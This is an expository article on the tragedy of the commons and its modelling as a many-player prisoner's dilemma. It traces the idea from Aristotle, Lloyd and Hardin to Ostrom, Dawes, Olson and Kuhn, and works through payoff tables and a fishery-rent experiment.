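# The Tragedy of the Commons and the Prisoner's Dilemma

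## Shared resources and the prisoner's dilemma

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse that follows when many people draw on one limited resource and nothing limits how much each of them takes. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps all the milk, but the cow eats grass that every herd depends on. Each herder therefore has a reason to add cows, and if they all do, the pasture gives out and they end up poorer than if they had all held back. Fisheries, forests, groundwater and irrigation canals can be overused in the same way. The biologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968).

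The prisoner's dilemma is a game in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of players, the choices open to them and the payoffs that follow. Each of its two players does better by making the selfish choice, whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both make it than when neither does. Social scientists often use the game to explain the tragedy of the commons, but it fits some cases well and others badly, and a good deal of policy has depended on whether it fits. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying communities that had avoided the tragedy without handing their resource to the state or dividing it among private owners.

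### What a common-pool resource is

A resource is a common-pool resource if excluding people from it is costly and what one person takes is no longer available to others. Fish and groundwater move, so fences do little to keep people from them. A forest stays in place, but its edge is long and guards cost money. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of the evidence that borrows Hardin's title, use the term subtractability for the way one person's use leaves less for others. When farmers pump an aquifer faster than it refills, each farmer's pumping raises the cost of lifting water for the rest. When one boat lands more fish, the others catch less for the same effort.

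A tragedy of the commons arises only when it is hard to keep people from using a resource and each person's use leaves less for others. Nobody can stop a passing ship from seeing a lighthouse, but the ship uses up none of the light, so more ships do no harm. A loaf of bread is gone once someone eats it, but the baker can refuse to hand it over until somebody pays.

The stock is the forest, the aquifer or the population of cod, and the units are the firewood, water and fish that people take from it. Many people can use one stock at the same time, but only one person can use each unit. A government can therefore grant private rights to units and leave the stock in common. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, points out that this is usual in fisheries, where a boat owner may hold a saleable right to a certain quantity of fish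 while nobody owns the fish still in the sea.

Neither trait settles who controls the resource. Feeny and colleagues distinguish four arrangements, which in practice often overlap:

| Arrangement | Who may use the resource | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open access | Anyone, with no rules about who or how much | Many offshore fisheries before the twentieth century |
| Common property | Members of a defined group, which keeps outsiders out and sets rules for its members | Coastal waters of Japanese fishing cooperatives |
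| Private property | An individual or a firm, and whoever they admit | A privately held forest |
| State property | Whoever the government admits, on its terms | Crown-owned rangeland |

The same stretch of coast could fall in any row of that table, and moving it to another row can change how people treat it even if the fish don't change. Private ownership of land may still leave the oil beneath it open to competing owners. In 1889 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court applied the "law of capture" to oil, so landowners owned only the oil that had already come up their wells. When several of them owned land above the same pool, each had a reason to pump before the neighbours did. They drilled more wells than the pool needed and got less oil out of it overall.

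Terms for shared resources vary between writers. Feeny and colleagues call the resource itself a "common-property resource" and the group-run arrangement "communal property". Ostrom calls the resource "common-pool", which leaves "common property" free to mean ownership or control by a group. Her usage lets a writer say, without contradiction, that a common-pool resource is nobody's common property.

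### Two herders on one meadow

Ostrom illustrates the link to the prisoner's dilemma with two herders who share a meadow that can feed L animals for a season. Each herder can cooperate by grazing L/2 animals, his share of the number that is best for the group, or defect by grazing more, as many as he thinks he can sell at a profit. The table gives the profits, with the first herder's number first.

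| | Second herder grazes L/2 | Second herder overgrazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First herder grazes L/2 | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| First herder overgrazes | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the second herder keeps to L/2, the first earns 11 by overgrazing and 10 by also keeping to L/2. If the second overgrazes, the first earns 0 by overgrazing too and −1 by keeping to L/2. Overgrazing therefore earns the first herder one more unit of profit in both cases. Game theorists call a choice that gives a player a higher payoff whatever the others do a dominant strategy. The second herder's position is identical, so overgrazing is the dominant strategy for both. Both overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept to L/2.

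That result is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The term is named after the mathematician John Nash. At 10, 10, either herder can gain one unit by adding animals. If only one herder overgrazes, the other can go from −1 to 0 by doing the same. At 0, 0, a herder who cuts back alone falls to −1, so neither has a reason to change. A Nash equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and here both herders would prefer 10, 10.

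Overgrazing adds 1 to a herder's own profit and takes 11 from the neighbour's. When both do it, each gains 1 from their own overgrazing and loses 11 from the other's, so each herder's profit falls from 10 to 0.

The payoffs in games of this kind are labelled T, R, P and S. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting alone (11 here). R, the reward, is what each player gets when both cooperate (10). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both defect (0). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets for cooperating alone (−1). Under the strict definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a symmetric two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting is better against a cooperator because T > R, and better against a defector because P > S, but both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate because R > P.

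The order of the payoffs is enough to produce the dilemma, but their size can affect which joint outcome is best. If T were 1,000 in the meadow game, two herders who took turns overgrazing would do far better than two who always held back. For this reason, some theorists also require that R be at least the average of T and S. Ostrom's numbers meet this condition, since that average is 5 and R is 10.

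The herders would overgraze even if they trusted each other. A herder who knew for certain that the neighbour would keep to L/2 would still earn more by overgrazing, so a promise to hold back changes nothing unless somebody can enforce it. A reliable fine of more than 1 unit would be enough. Each herder needs to know only their own profits to make this choice.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950, before anyone applied it to pastures. They were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked for the military. They had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to see whether real people would learn to reach the Nash equilibrium, and they suspected that equilibria were a poor guide to how a game ought to turn out. Albert Tucker, another mathematician, made up the story about prisoners for an audience of psychologists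 at Stanford. In the usual version, a prosecutor makes the same offer to two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a lesser charge. In the terms of the game, a suspect who stays silent cooperates and one who confesses defects.

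Hardin did not describe his herdsmen as being in a prisoner's dilemma; Ostrom cites two papers by Dawes, from 1973 and 1975, for that formulation. She thinks the prisoners' story is likely to mislead anyone who takes it as a description of a real pasture. The prisoners cannot change the terms of their deal because they are in jail and the district attorney sets the terms, but people who share a meadow can sometimes meet, agree on new rules and change what they gain by overgrazing.

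### From Aristotle to Hardin

Aristotle remarked that whatever belongs to the greatest number gets the least care. In *The Banality of the Commons*, a history of the argument before Hardin, Banner (2018) finds the same idea throughout English farming books of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, most of whose writers wanted landowners to enclose the common fields. Walter Blith, writing in the 1650s, estimated that an enclosed pasture was worth nearly a thousand pounds and a matching common one three hundred. Blith also thought that people who overstocked the commons did not profit in the end, because every four or five years disease spread through the crowded sheep and wiped out their gains. Defenders of the common fields replied that the critics had their facts wrong, because the fields were not open to everyone and established norms governed their use.

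William Forster Lloyd, professor of political economy at Oxford, turned the farmers' common observation into an argument about incentives in lectures on population published in 1833. Thomas Malthus had predicted that population would outgrow the food supply, and blamed this largely on passion overcoming judgement. Lloyd replied that perfectly prudent people would produce the same result. If two people share a purse, he argued, each spends a guinea from it as freely as half a guinea of their own, because the other bears half the loss. With many partners, the motive to save disappears. He applied the same reasoning to cattle. An animal added to a farmer's own field eats grass that the farmer's other animals would have eaten, but one added to a common takes most of its food from other people's herds. Lloyd then compared the labour market to a common on which every newborn child gains the right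 to graze, so parents who foresaw the trouble would still have no private reason to have fewer children.

The economists' version came from the study of fisheries. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced overfishing to the fact that the sea's resources yield no rent, meaning that users earn no more from them than the same effort would earn elsewhere. A fisherman gains nothing by leaving a fish for tomorrow if someone else will take it first.

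Hardin's essay, published in *Science* fourteen years later, was also about population. Hardin wanted limits on the freedom to have children, and one subheading reads "Freedom to Breed is Intolerable". As Banner recounts, Hardin held that a welfare state spreads the cost of a large family over everybody, so parents have more children than they would if they bore the whole cost themselves. The herdsmen are an illustration borrowed from Lloyd and take up about five short paragraphs. Each herdsman gets the entire gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined.

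Where people can divide a resource, as with land for growing food, Hardin recommended private property "or something formally like it". Nobody can fence the air or a river, so against pollution he recommended laws and taxes that make it cheaper to clean up than to dump. He called the general remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected, and gave parking meters, taxes and the law against robbing banks as examples. He conceded that private property passed on by inheritance is unjust, but considered it better than ruin.

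Readers soon forgot the essay's argument about overpopulation. A 1975 collection of readings on property law reprinted the essay to show why the law should let one person exclude others from a resource, and its introduction left out overpopulation. Banner, who first read the essay as a law student in 1986, never heard population discussed in class. He thinks the essay succeeded because it was short, used no mathematics beyond adding and subtracting one, and had a memorable title for something everyone already half knew. Hardin credited Lloyd in 1968 but not Gordon. In *Ethical Implications of Carrying Capacity*, Hardin (1977) named Aristotle, Lloyd and Gordon as forerunners and said that the public had not been ready to listen before the 1960s.

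### Open access mistaken for common property

Hardin's pasture is "open to all", which puts it in the first row of the table above, and his prediction is sound for that row. Feeny and colleagues agree that the evidence on open access mostly supports his prediction, and the classic case is whales in the open ocean. But Hardin called the pasture simply "the commons", and many readers took his argument to cover every shared resource, including those with a closed list of users and strict rules. As early as 1975, Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy* that economists had misunderstood common property, which they thought had served people well since prehistory.

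In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) conceded that the biggest mistake in his original essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He and Lloyd had analysed only commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. He maintained that an unmanaged commons still ends in ruin, while a managed one may succeed or fail depending on the details.

This is a significant concession, since it means ruin is not inevitable on a pasture with working rules. But it is narrower than it looks, because Hardin used "managed" to mean under either socialism or private enterprise, the two options he had listed in 1978. A village that owns its grazing land together and fines its own members fits neither very well, though it fits his phrase "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" better than his example of parking meters does.

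The mistake matters because it can turn a working arrangement into the tragedy Hardin warned about. An official who believes that villagers sharing a forest are bound to destroy it will take the forest away from them. But the villagers were keeping outsiders out and limiting the cutting. Unless the state replaces them with enough honest guards, nobody does either job, and the forest becomes open access in practice, though not in law. Ostrom describes this happening in several countries that nationalised village forests. The agencies wrote elaborate regulations but could not hire enough foresters to enforce them, and they paid those they did hire so little that many lived partly on bribes.

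Nepal is the most cited case. The government, alarmed at the loss of trees, nationalised the forests in 1957. According to Feeny and colleagues, villagers who had lost control of nearby woods often began to take what they could before others did, and deforestation sped up. In 1976 the government started experimenting with giving control back to communities. Without a comparison group, this sequence cannot show how much of the extra felling the change in ownership caused. Hardin's essay cannot have prompted the nationalisation, which came eleven years earlier. The belief that shared land is ownerless was much older. In the 1860s the British colonial government in New Zealand set up a court to convert Maori land rights into English-style titles, and in 1887 the United States passed the Dawes Act to do much the same to Native American land. Banner reports that officials justified such schemes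 partly by arguing that common ownership was inefficient. The schemes also made it easier for settlers to buy the land.

The hunting and fishing grounds of indigenous communities around James Bay, in northern Canada, are a better test because the arrangement there changed back and forth on the same land. The communal system collapsed when outsiders pushed in and recovered when the communities regained the power to exclude them. Feeny and colleagues count at least two such cycles since the nineteenth century. They also say that communities holding a resource in common usually manage to exclude outsiders. They base this on published case studies rather than a representative sample, and researchers are less likely to have written about arrangements that collapsed early. They also report many failures, often after a powerful group seized the resource or new markets increased the pressure on it.

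The confusion lasted partly because rules that users make for themselves are easy to overlook. In a 1980 speech, Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, described free fisheries in which everyone fishes as he wants and ends up ruining his neighbour and himself. Ostrom objects that many Canadian fisheries did not work this way. She writes that when no government agency enforces a limit, some analysts presume that nobody does, so they see an open pasture even where the herders have agreed on a limit and watch one another to enforce it.

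## Hardin's herdsmen as a prisoner's dilemma with many players

Ostrom's meadow has two herders, while Garrett Hardin's pasture is open to everyone. Hardin puts a herdsman's gain from one more animal at "nearly +1" and his share of the damage at a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. A small game shows how the herdsmen's choices affect one another and how much they lose together, which Hardin did not work out.

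### One more animal

Suppose that n herders share a pasture that already carries as many animals as it should, and each must decide whether to add one more. Each added animal gives its owner a gain of 1 and does total damage d, which all n herders share equally, so each loses d/n. If nobody adds an animal, everybody gets 0. If k herders add one each, those k get 1 − kd/n apiece and the others get −kd/n.

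If j of the other herders each add an animal, a herder gets 1 − (j + 1)d/n by adding one too and −jd/n by holding back, so adding is better by 1 − d/n. This difference doesn't depend on j, so the herder doesn't have to guess what the neighbours will do. When d is less than n, adding an animal is the dominant strategy. For the group, the animal brings in 1 and does d in damage, so it is a net loss when d is more than 1. If d is between 1 and n, every herder gains by adding an animal, but they all lose when everyone does it. If d is greater than n, the owner's share of the damage is more than the animal earns, so even a selfish herder holds back.

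In *The Commons Dilemma Game*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1973) proposed a game with this structure for ten players and real money. Each player gets $20, a player who defects gets another $100, and all ten split a $120 penalty for every defection. A defector's share of their own penalty is $12, so defecting pays $88 more whatever the others do. If all ten defect, each ends up with nothing instead of the $20 they would get if nobody defected.

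Hardin's figures put d at about 1, the bottom of the range. If ten herders each add an animal, each gains 1, loses ten shares of 0.1 and ends up at 0. If only one herder adds an animal, that herder takes 0.9 from the other nine, but the group is no poorer. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, remarks that a case like this merely redistributes wealth and is hardly a dilemma. The ruin Hardin predicted requires each added animal to destroy more than it earns. That is plausible on a pasture past its carrying capacity, the number of animals it can support, but his calculation does not include it.

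The table gives the four extreme outcomes for a group of ten and for a pair.

| What happens | Payoff to the herder | n = 10, d = 3 | n = 2, d = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The herder adds an animal and nobody else does | 1 − d/n | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Nobody adds an animal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody adds an animal | 1 − d | −2 | −0.5 |
| Everybody else adds an animal and the herder does not | −(n − 1)d/n | −2.7 | −0.75 |

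In the group of ten, each added animal earns its owner 1 and lowers every herder's payoff by 0.3, including the owner's. A herder who adds one alone gains 0.7. If all ten add one, each earns 1 and loses 3, a net loss of 2. A herder who holds back while the other nine each add one loses 2.7, so adding one would have been better by 0.7.

With two herders, the four rows are T, R, P and S, and they are in the order that defines the prisoner's dilemma: 0.25 > 0 > −0.5 > −0.75. The damage has to be smaller here because, if d were 3, each herder would bear 1.5 of the damage from their own animal, which earns only 1, and neither would add one. Ostrom's meadow is the same game with different numbers. Her herders start from 10, and an overgrazer gains 12 but causes damage of 22, which the two herders split. The payoffs, in the same order, are 11, 10, 0 and −1.

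Dawes also proved that the many-player game is identical to a set of two-player ones, in which each player plays a prisoner's dilemma against every other player at the same time and has to make the same choice in all of them. With ten herders, a herder's payoff in each of the nine paired games is about 0.08 for adding an animal alone, 0 if neither adds one, −0.22 if both do and −0.3 for holding back alone. Multiplying these payoffs by nine gives the ten-herder column of the table.

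This works only if defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the partner does, which is not true of every prisoner's dilemma. In Dawes's version, a robber who confesses saves one year in jail if the partner stays silent (none instead of one) and five years if the partner confesses (five instead of ten). No pair of herders in this game could face payoffs like the robbers'.

### Why a larger group is more tempted

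As n grows, the owner's share of the damage shrinks and the gain from adding an animal, 1 − d/n, approaches 1. If d is 3, the gain is 0.25 in a group of four, 0.7 in a group of ten and 0.97 in a group of a hundred. Each herder's loss when everybody adds an animal is 2 in all three groups. Herders in a large group therefore have a stronger reason to overgraze, though each would gain just as much from a limit that everyone kept. Because the gain never reaches 1, a fine of 1 that was certain to be imposed would deter a selfish herder in a group of any size.

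That argument assumes that the herders divide a fixed amount of damage. This is reasonable for grass, since a cow eats the same amount however many herders there are, but less reasonable for smoke. If a chimney harms each person who breathes the air by a set amount, its owner loses as much in a city as in a village, so a larger population increases the total harm but not the temptation to pollute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and Brooks argue that in realistic cases of shared benefits the incentive to defect does not depend on the number of players.

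Marwell and Schmitt reported in 1972 that people defected more in a three-person game than in a two-person one. A player gained exactly 2 by defecting in either game, so something other than the size of the gain must have caused the difference, perhaps the difficulty of influencing two people at once. Dawes called the result unsurprising because the gain from defecting in the commons game rises with the number of players, but he conceded in a footnote that the two-person payoffs would have needed changing for the games to be strictly equivalent.

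The best-known argument about group size predates Hardin's essay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson challenged the belief that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. He argued that rational, self-interested people will not do so "unless the number of individuals is quite small" or something such as coercion makes them. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) writes that this became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and objects that many people vote, pay their taxes honestly and put effort into voluntary associations.

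Olson used trade unions as an example. A union wins higher wages for everyone in the workplace, including workers who never paid dues. As the workforce grows, one worker's dues make less difference to whether the union succeeds, but they cost the worker just as much. Olson concluded that unions need the closed shop, a rule that only members may work there.

In 1973 Messick turned this into a calculation, which Dawes summarises. Suppose that the union's chance of success equals the share of workers who join, so that in a workforce of N, one more member raises the chance by 1/N. If success would be worth 30 times the dues to each worker, joining pays in a workplace of fewer than 30 people and does not pay in a larger one. With 300 workers, nobody joins, although each would have gained a net 29 times the dues if they all had. Dawes showed that this is the commons game. The dues a worker saves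 correspond to the money from the extra animal, and the chance of success lost by not joining corresponds to the damage.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer objected in 1970 that the size of the group need not matter. A contribution is decisive when the effort would otherwise fall short by exactly that amount, and they saw no reason for this to be less likely in a large group. Dawes thought it was obviously less likely in the cases Olson had in mind, since a candidate for city council is more likely to lose by three votes than a candidate for governor is.

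Ostrom points out in *Reflections on the commons* that Olson left open whether groups of intermediate size would provide for themselves. He defined such groups by how noticeable each person's actions were, though people often take his claim to be about the number of members. In the herders' game, the gain of 0.7 from adding an animal assumes that the other nine carry on as before. If they would notice the new cow and each add one in reply, the choice is between 0 and −2, and the herder should hold back. The others can reply only if the herders go on sharing the pasture after the first cow arrives, so a game played only once leaves out such replies.

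David Hume had made the same observation in 1739–40, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, because each knows that the project will stop if he fails to do his part, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. Small groups usually find it easier to notice who is shirking, though thirty crews who land their fish at one quay may know more about each other's catches than five farmers with private wells know about each other's pumping.

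### How the pasture became a prisoner's dilemma

Vilfredo Pareto described this reasoning in 1916, before the prisoner's dilemma was devised. He wrote that if everyone except one person refrains from doing something harmful, the community loses very little, while that person gains far more than he loses as one of its members. In the herders' game, this means that d/n is much smaller than 1. During the 1960s psychologists ran many experiments on the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and according to the National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), researchers also began to extend the idea to groups. The book treats Olson's work and Hardin's essay as two important publications of that period.

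Neither made the formal connection. The political scientist Russell Hardin, not to be confused with Garrett, made it for Olson's problem in *Collective action as an agreeable n-prisoners' dilemma* (1971). He showed that under Olson's assumptions, group members who could contribute to a shared benefit are in a prisoner's dilemma with n players. He also questioned Olson's distinction between intermediate groups and "latent" ones, which are so large that nobody notices whether one member contributes, arguing that the game has the same logical form in both and that any difference in how often people cooperate is only statistical. Dawes then made the connection for Lloyd's and Garrett Hardin's pasture in 1973, and extended it in the 1974 paper, which came out as a book chapter in 1975. Later writers who treat Olson's groups, the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma as one problem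 are combining an argument about people who won't contribute with one about people who won't limit their use of a shared resource.

Russell Hardin called his dilemma "agreeable" because he had proved that the outcome in which everyone contributes and everyone benefits would beat any other realizable outcome in a majority vote. Suppose the ten herders compare keeping the limit with letting some of them add an animal. Three herders who add animals get 0.1 each, but if a fourth joins them, all four fall below 0. At most three of the ten can therefore prefer breaking the limit, and the other seven would outvote them. Selfish herders who would each break an unenforced limit can still vote for an enforced one, which is Garrett Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

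Such a vote is less certain when some herders have less at stake than others. Dawes warned that a player who profits from defecting and bears little of the penalty may be better off when everybody defects. Suppose one of the ten keeps most of his cattle elsewhere and loses only 0.05 for each extra animal on the common. If everyone adds one, he gains 1 and loses 0.5. He will vote against the limit, and he is not in a dilemma, although his neighbours are. Dawes compared such players to industries that share the dirty air they create but profit from the pollution far more than anyone else.

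### Three conditions for a many-player dilemma

With two players, the order T > R > P > S settles whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma. With ten there are many more outcomes to rank, and theorists do not all use the same definition. Molander (1992), in *The Prevalence of Free Riding*, studied whether cooperation could evolve in such games and found that groups of three or more were less favourable to it than pairs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his definition, a game is a many-player prisoner's dilemma if it meets three conditions:

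- Cooperators and defectors both get strictly more as the number of cooperators rises.
- Defecting pays strictly more than cooperating, however many others cooperate.
- The total payoff of all the players rises strictly every time a defector becomes a cooperator.

The herders' game meets all of these conditions when d is between 1 and n. If one herder takes an added animal off the pasture, each of the others gains d/n, whether or not they have added one. Whatever the others do, adding an animal earns a herder 1 − d/n more than holding back, which is positive because d is less than n. A herder who takes an added animal off loses the 1 it earned but saves the group d, so the total rises by d − 1, which is positive because d is more than 1.

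T > R > P > S does not guarantee that the condition about the total payoff holds. If T were 1,000 in Ostrom's meadow game, the game would still be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But the herders' total would be 999 with one overgrazer and 20 with none, so the game would fail Molander's test. Dawes had used much the same conditions in 1974, and showed that the condition about the total also guarantees that players with identical payoffs all do better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

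### A pasture that can fill up and run out

In the herders' game, every extra animal does the same damage, but this isn't true in Dawes's own illustration. Ten people each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a pasture that can feed only ten. Adding an eleventh bull reduces every animal's weight to 900 pounds. Its owner now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the herd's total weight falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. If everyone adds a second bull, Dawes writes, they all end up with nothing.

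Suppose that each extra bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal, which fits that ending. An owner with two bulls loses weight on both, so adding a bull becomes less attractive as more owners do it. An owner gains 800 pounds by adding a bull alone, but nothing once eight others have done so. If nine others have, adding a bull turns one animal of 100 pounds into two that weigh nothing, so it is not a dominant strategy. Selfish owners would stop after eight or nine extra bulls, though by then they would be much poorer than when they started.

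Garrett Hardin's text also describes a pasture where the damage depends on how many animals are already there. He wrote that wars, poaching and disease may keep people and cattle below the carrying capacity for centuries, and that the trouble begins only when they no longer do. The philosopher Steven Kuhn takes this literally in the prisoner's dilemma entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised October 2025). He gives each herdsman a single cow, and a herdsman defects by grazing it on the pasture and cooperates by keeping it off. The pasture can feed a few cows with almost no harm. Once it is far enough past its capacity, more cows do no more damage because the pasture is already ruined. A herdsman who keeps his cow off hardly cares what condition the pasture is in.

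Kuhn draws curves, but a made-up example with ten herders shows the same thing. The pasture feeds up to four cows well, and each is then worth 1 to its owner. Beyond four, each extra cow lowers the value of every cow, until at eight they are all worth 0. Herders who keep their cows off get 0.1 if the pasture is in good condition and nothing otherwise. The 0.1 might be the value of having a reserve for a dry year.

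| Cows on the pasture | Each herder who grazes gets | Each herder who stays off gets | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This game meets none of Molander's conditions. When ten cows are on the pasture and one leaves, nobody gains, because the grass is already gone. Defecting does not always give a higher payoff, since a herdsman gets 0 whether he adds an eighth cow or keeps it off. The total payoff also does not keep rising as more herdsmen hold back. It is highest at 4.6, with four cows grazing, and drops to 1 if those four leave.

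Kuhn calls a game like this a "mild" prisoner's dilemma. A herder is never worse off, and sometimes better off, when others hold back. Grazing never gives a lower payoff than staying off, and sometimes gives a higher one. Everyone also prefers a pasture with no cows to one with ten, though only by 0.1 each. But an untouched pasture is not the best outcome, and Kuhn thinks it plainly isn't what Hardin's herdsmen should want.

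The earlier game differs from Kuhn's pasture in three assumptions. First, herders who cooperate keep their usual animals on a full pasture and only refrain from adding more, so universal restraint leaves the pasture properly used, not empty. Second, they suffer as much from overgrazing as those who cause it, because their own animals graze there, whereas Kuhn's cooperators have nothing on the pasture to lose. Third, each extra animal does the same damage, with no harmless first few and no point at which the grass runs out. The earlier game describes a full pasture well when herders are considering adding a few more animals, but it cannot describe everything from an empty meadow to bare ground. Hardin's claim that each man will add animals "without limit" goes beyond what the game supports, since nobody gains from putting a cow where there is nothing to eat.

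This is why two entries in the same encyclopedia can disagree. *The Free Rider Problem* classes the tragedy of the commons as a many-player prisoner's dilemma in which free access uses up a resource. Its definition requires that defecting be better whatever the others do, which is true in the simple game but not on Kuhn's ruined pasture. In *Institutions Matter*, Grossman and Cole (2010) reject the label, arguing much as Ostrom does that herders, unlike prisoners, can change their payoffs. They prefer a model closer to an assurance game, in which each herder does better by holding back if the others do too.

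The choice of model also affects what a fine should be. In the simple game, the temptation to graze is the same however many people hold back, and a fine large enough to stop everyone produces the best result. On Kuhn's pasture, the temptation grows as more people hold back, because the grass gets better for anyone who grazes. In the example, grazing gains a herder nothing if seven others already graze, 0.5 if five do, and 0.9 if three or fewer do. A charge of 1 per cow would keep all ten cows off and leave good grass uneaten. A charge of 0.7 would leave four cows on the pasture, the best number for the group.

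## When users choose how much to take

In the herders' games so far, each player had two moves. Real users choose how much to take. A herder decides how many animals to graze, and a fishing crew decides how many nets to set and how many days to spend at sea. They can overuse a resource a little or a lot, and the amount that benefits one user most usually depends on how much the others take.

### How a fishery loses its rent

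The rent that Gordon found missing from fisheries disappears because of how skippers choose where to fish. Suppose boats can work a rich ground or a poor one, and the catch per boat on the rich ground falls as more boats arrive. A skipper expects the average catch, so he goes to the rich ground as long as its average is higher. He doesn't consider how much his boat reduces the others' catches. Boats keep arriving until the average catch is the same on both grounds. By then the fishermen have spent the whole rent on unneeded boats and crews.

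A single owner of the rich ground would stop sending boats much earlier. Part of what a new boat lands would have gone to the boats already there, so each new boat adds less to the total catch than the average catch per boat. The owner would send another boat only if it added more to the total than it could catch on the poor ground.

Gordon had surveyed the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, in 1951. Lobster landings there had not risen for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. The fishermen earned little.

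Few real fisheries look like the two grounds. According to *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, in the magazine *Choices*, only bottom-dwelling fish tend to stay put, and few of those keep to so definite an area. Gordon warned that his model did not apply to most fisheries. But the argument about rent requires only that the return falls as use grows and that users have some other way to earn a living. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, give the general condition that where nobody limits entry, people keep joining until total revenue equals total cost. They apply it to a fish population that shrinks as people fish it, but the rent disappears even from a resource that renews itself completely every day.

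### Eight users and one resource

Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues Roy Gardner and James Walker created a resource of that simpler kind in a laboratory at Indiana University. In the experiment, which Ostrom describes in *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005), eight players each receive 10 tokens a round, or 25 in another version, and divide them between two uses. One pays 5 cents a token regardless of what the others do, like a job in a local factory. The other is the common resource, though the instructions called both "markets" and did not mention fish or timber.

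EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page on a teaching website for experimental economics, gives the resource's yield as 23X − 0.25X² cents when the eight players together put in X tokens. The players share this in proportion to their tokens, so every token in the resource earns 23 − 0.25X cents. Each added token lowers the return on every token by a quarter of a cent. Since a token could earn 5 cents elsewhere, the rent is 18 − 0.25X cents per token, or 18X − 0.25X² cents for the group.

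The group earns the most rent, 324 cents, with 36 tokens in total. An extra token earns a rent of 18 − 0.25X cents but lowers the rent on each of the X tokens already there by a quarter of a cent. Adding it therefore helps the group only while 18 − 0.25X is greater than 0.25X, that is, while X is below 36. Each of the eight players would put in 4.5 tokens or, if tokens cannot be split, four would put in 5 and four would put in 4.

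A player who has put in x tokens bears the loss only on those x tokens. Adding another is profitable as long as 18 − 0.25X is greater than 0.25x, so the player stops when x = 72 − X. Since the total X is the same for everyone, all eight players stop at the same number of tokens. X is then 8x, and solving x = 72 − 8x gives x = 8. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore 8 tokens each and 64 in total, with a rent of 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

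Under open access, new users would keep arriving until the rent per token fell to zero, which is Gordon's result. This happens at 72 tokens.

| Tokens in the resource | Each token earns | The resource yields | The same tokens would earn elsewhere | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36 (best for the group) | 14 | 504 | 180 | 324 |
| 46 (largest yield) | 11.5 | 529 | 230 | 299 |
| 64 (eight users in equilibrium) | 7 | 448 | 320 | 128 |
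| 72 (open access) | 5 | 360 | 360 | 0 |

The resource yields less at 72 tokens than at 36. The yield is largest at 46 tokens, but this is still more than is best for the group, because the last ten tokens add only 25 cents and would have earned 50 cents elsewhere. A fishery managed for the largest catch is overfished in the same economic sense, even if the fish are in no danger.

In the 10-token version, each player earns 66 cents a round in equilibrium and would earn 91 cents if the group maximized its total earnings. Groups that couldn't talk put in close to the equilibrium total, though few players put in exactly 8 tokens.

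### What happens as the number of users grows

The same reasoning works for any number of users. With n users, each still stops when x equals 72 − X, so X = n(72 − X), which gives a total of 72n/(n + 1) tokens. By the rent formula, the group then keeps 4n/(n + 1)² of the best possible rent.

| Users | Tokens in the resource | Share of the best rent | Rent for each user, in cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
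| 1 | 36 | 100% | 324 |
| 2 | 48 | 89% | 144 |
| 4 | 57.6 | 64% | 51.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 40% | 16 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 18% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 71.3 | 4% | 0.1 |

A single user takes the best amount because that user bears the whole loss from taking more. Two users already take a third too much, but lose only a ninth of the rent. Most of the damage comes as the group grows from two to twenty, after which little rent is left and the result is close to open access. Li and colleagues describe a standard measure of this waste, the "price of anarchy", defined as the best total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Measured in rent, it is about 2.5 for eight users and 25 for a hundred.

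Each newcomer gains less than the other users lose. If a ninth user joins the eight, each user cuts back to 7.2 tokens and earns 13 cents of rent. The newcomer gains 13 cents, but the original eight lose about 3 cents each, or 24 in all. A newcomer gains something however many users there already are, so people who can earn only 5 cents a token elsewhere will keep coming unless somebody stops them.

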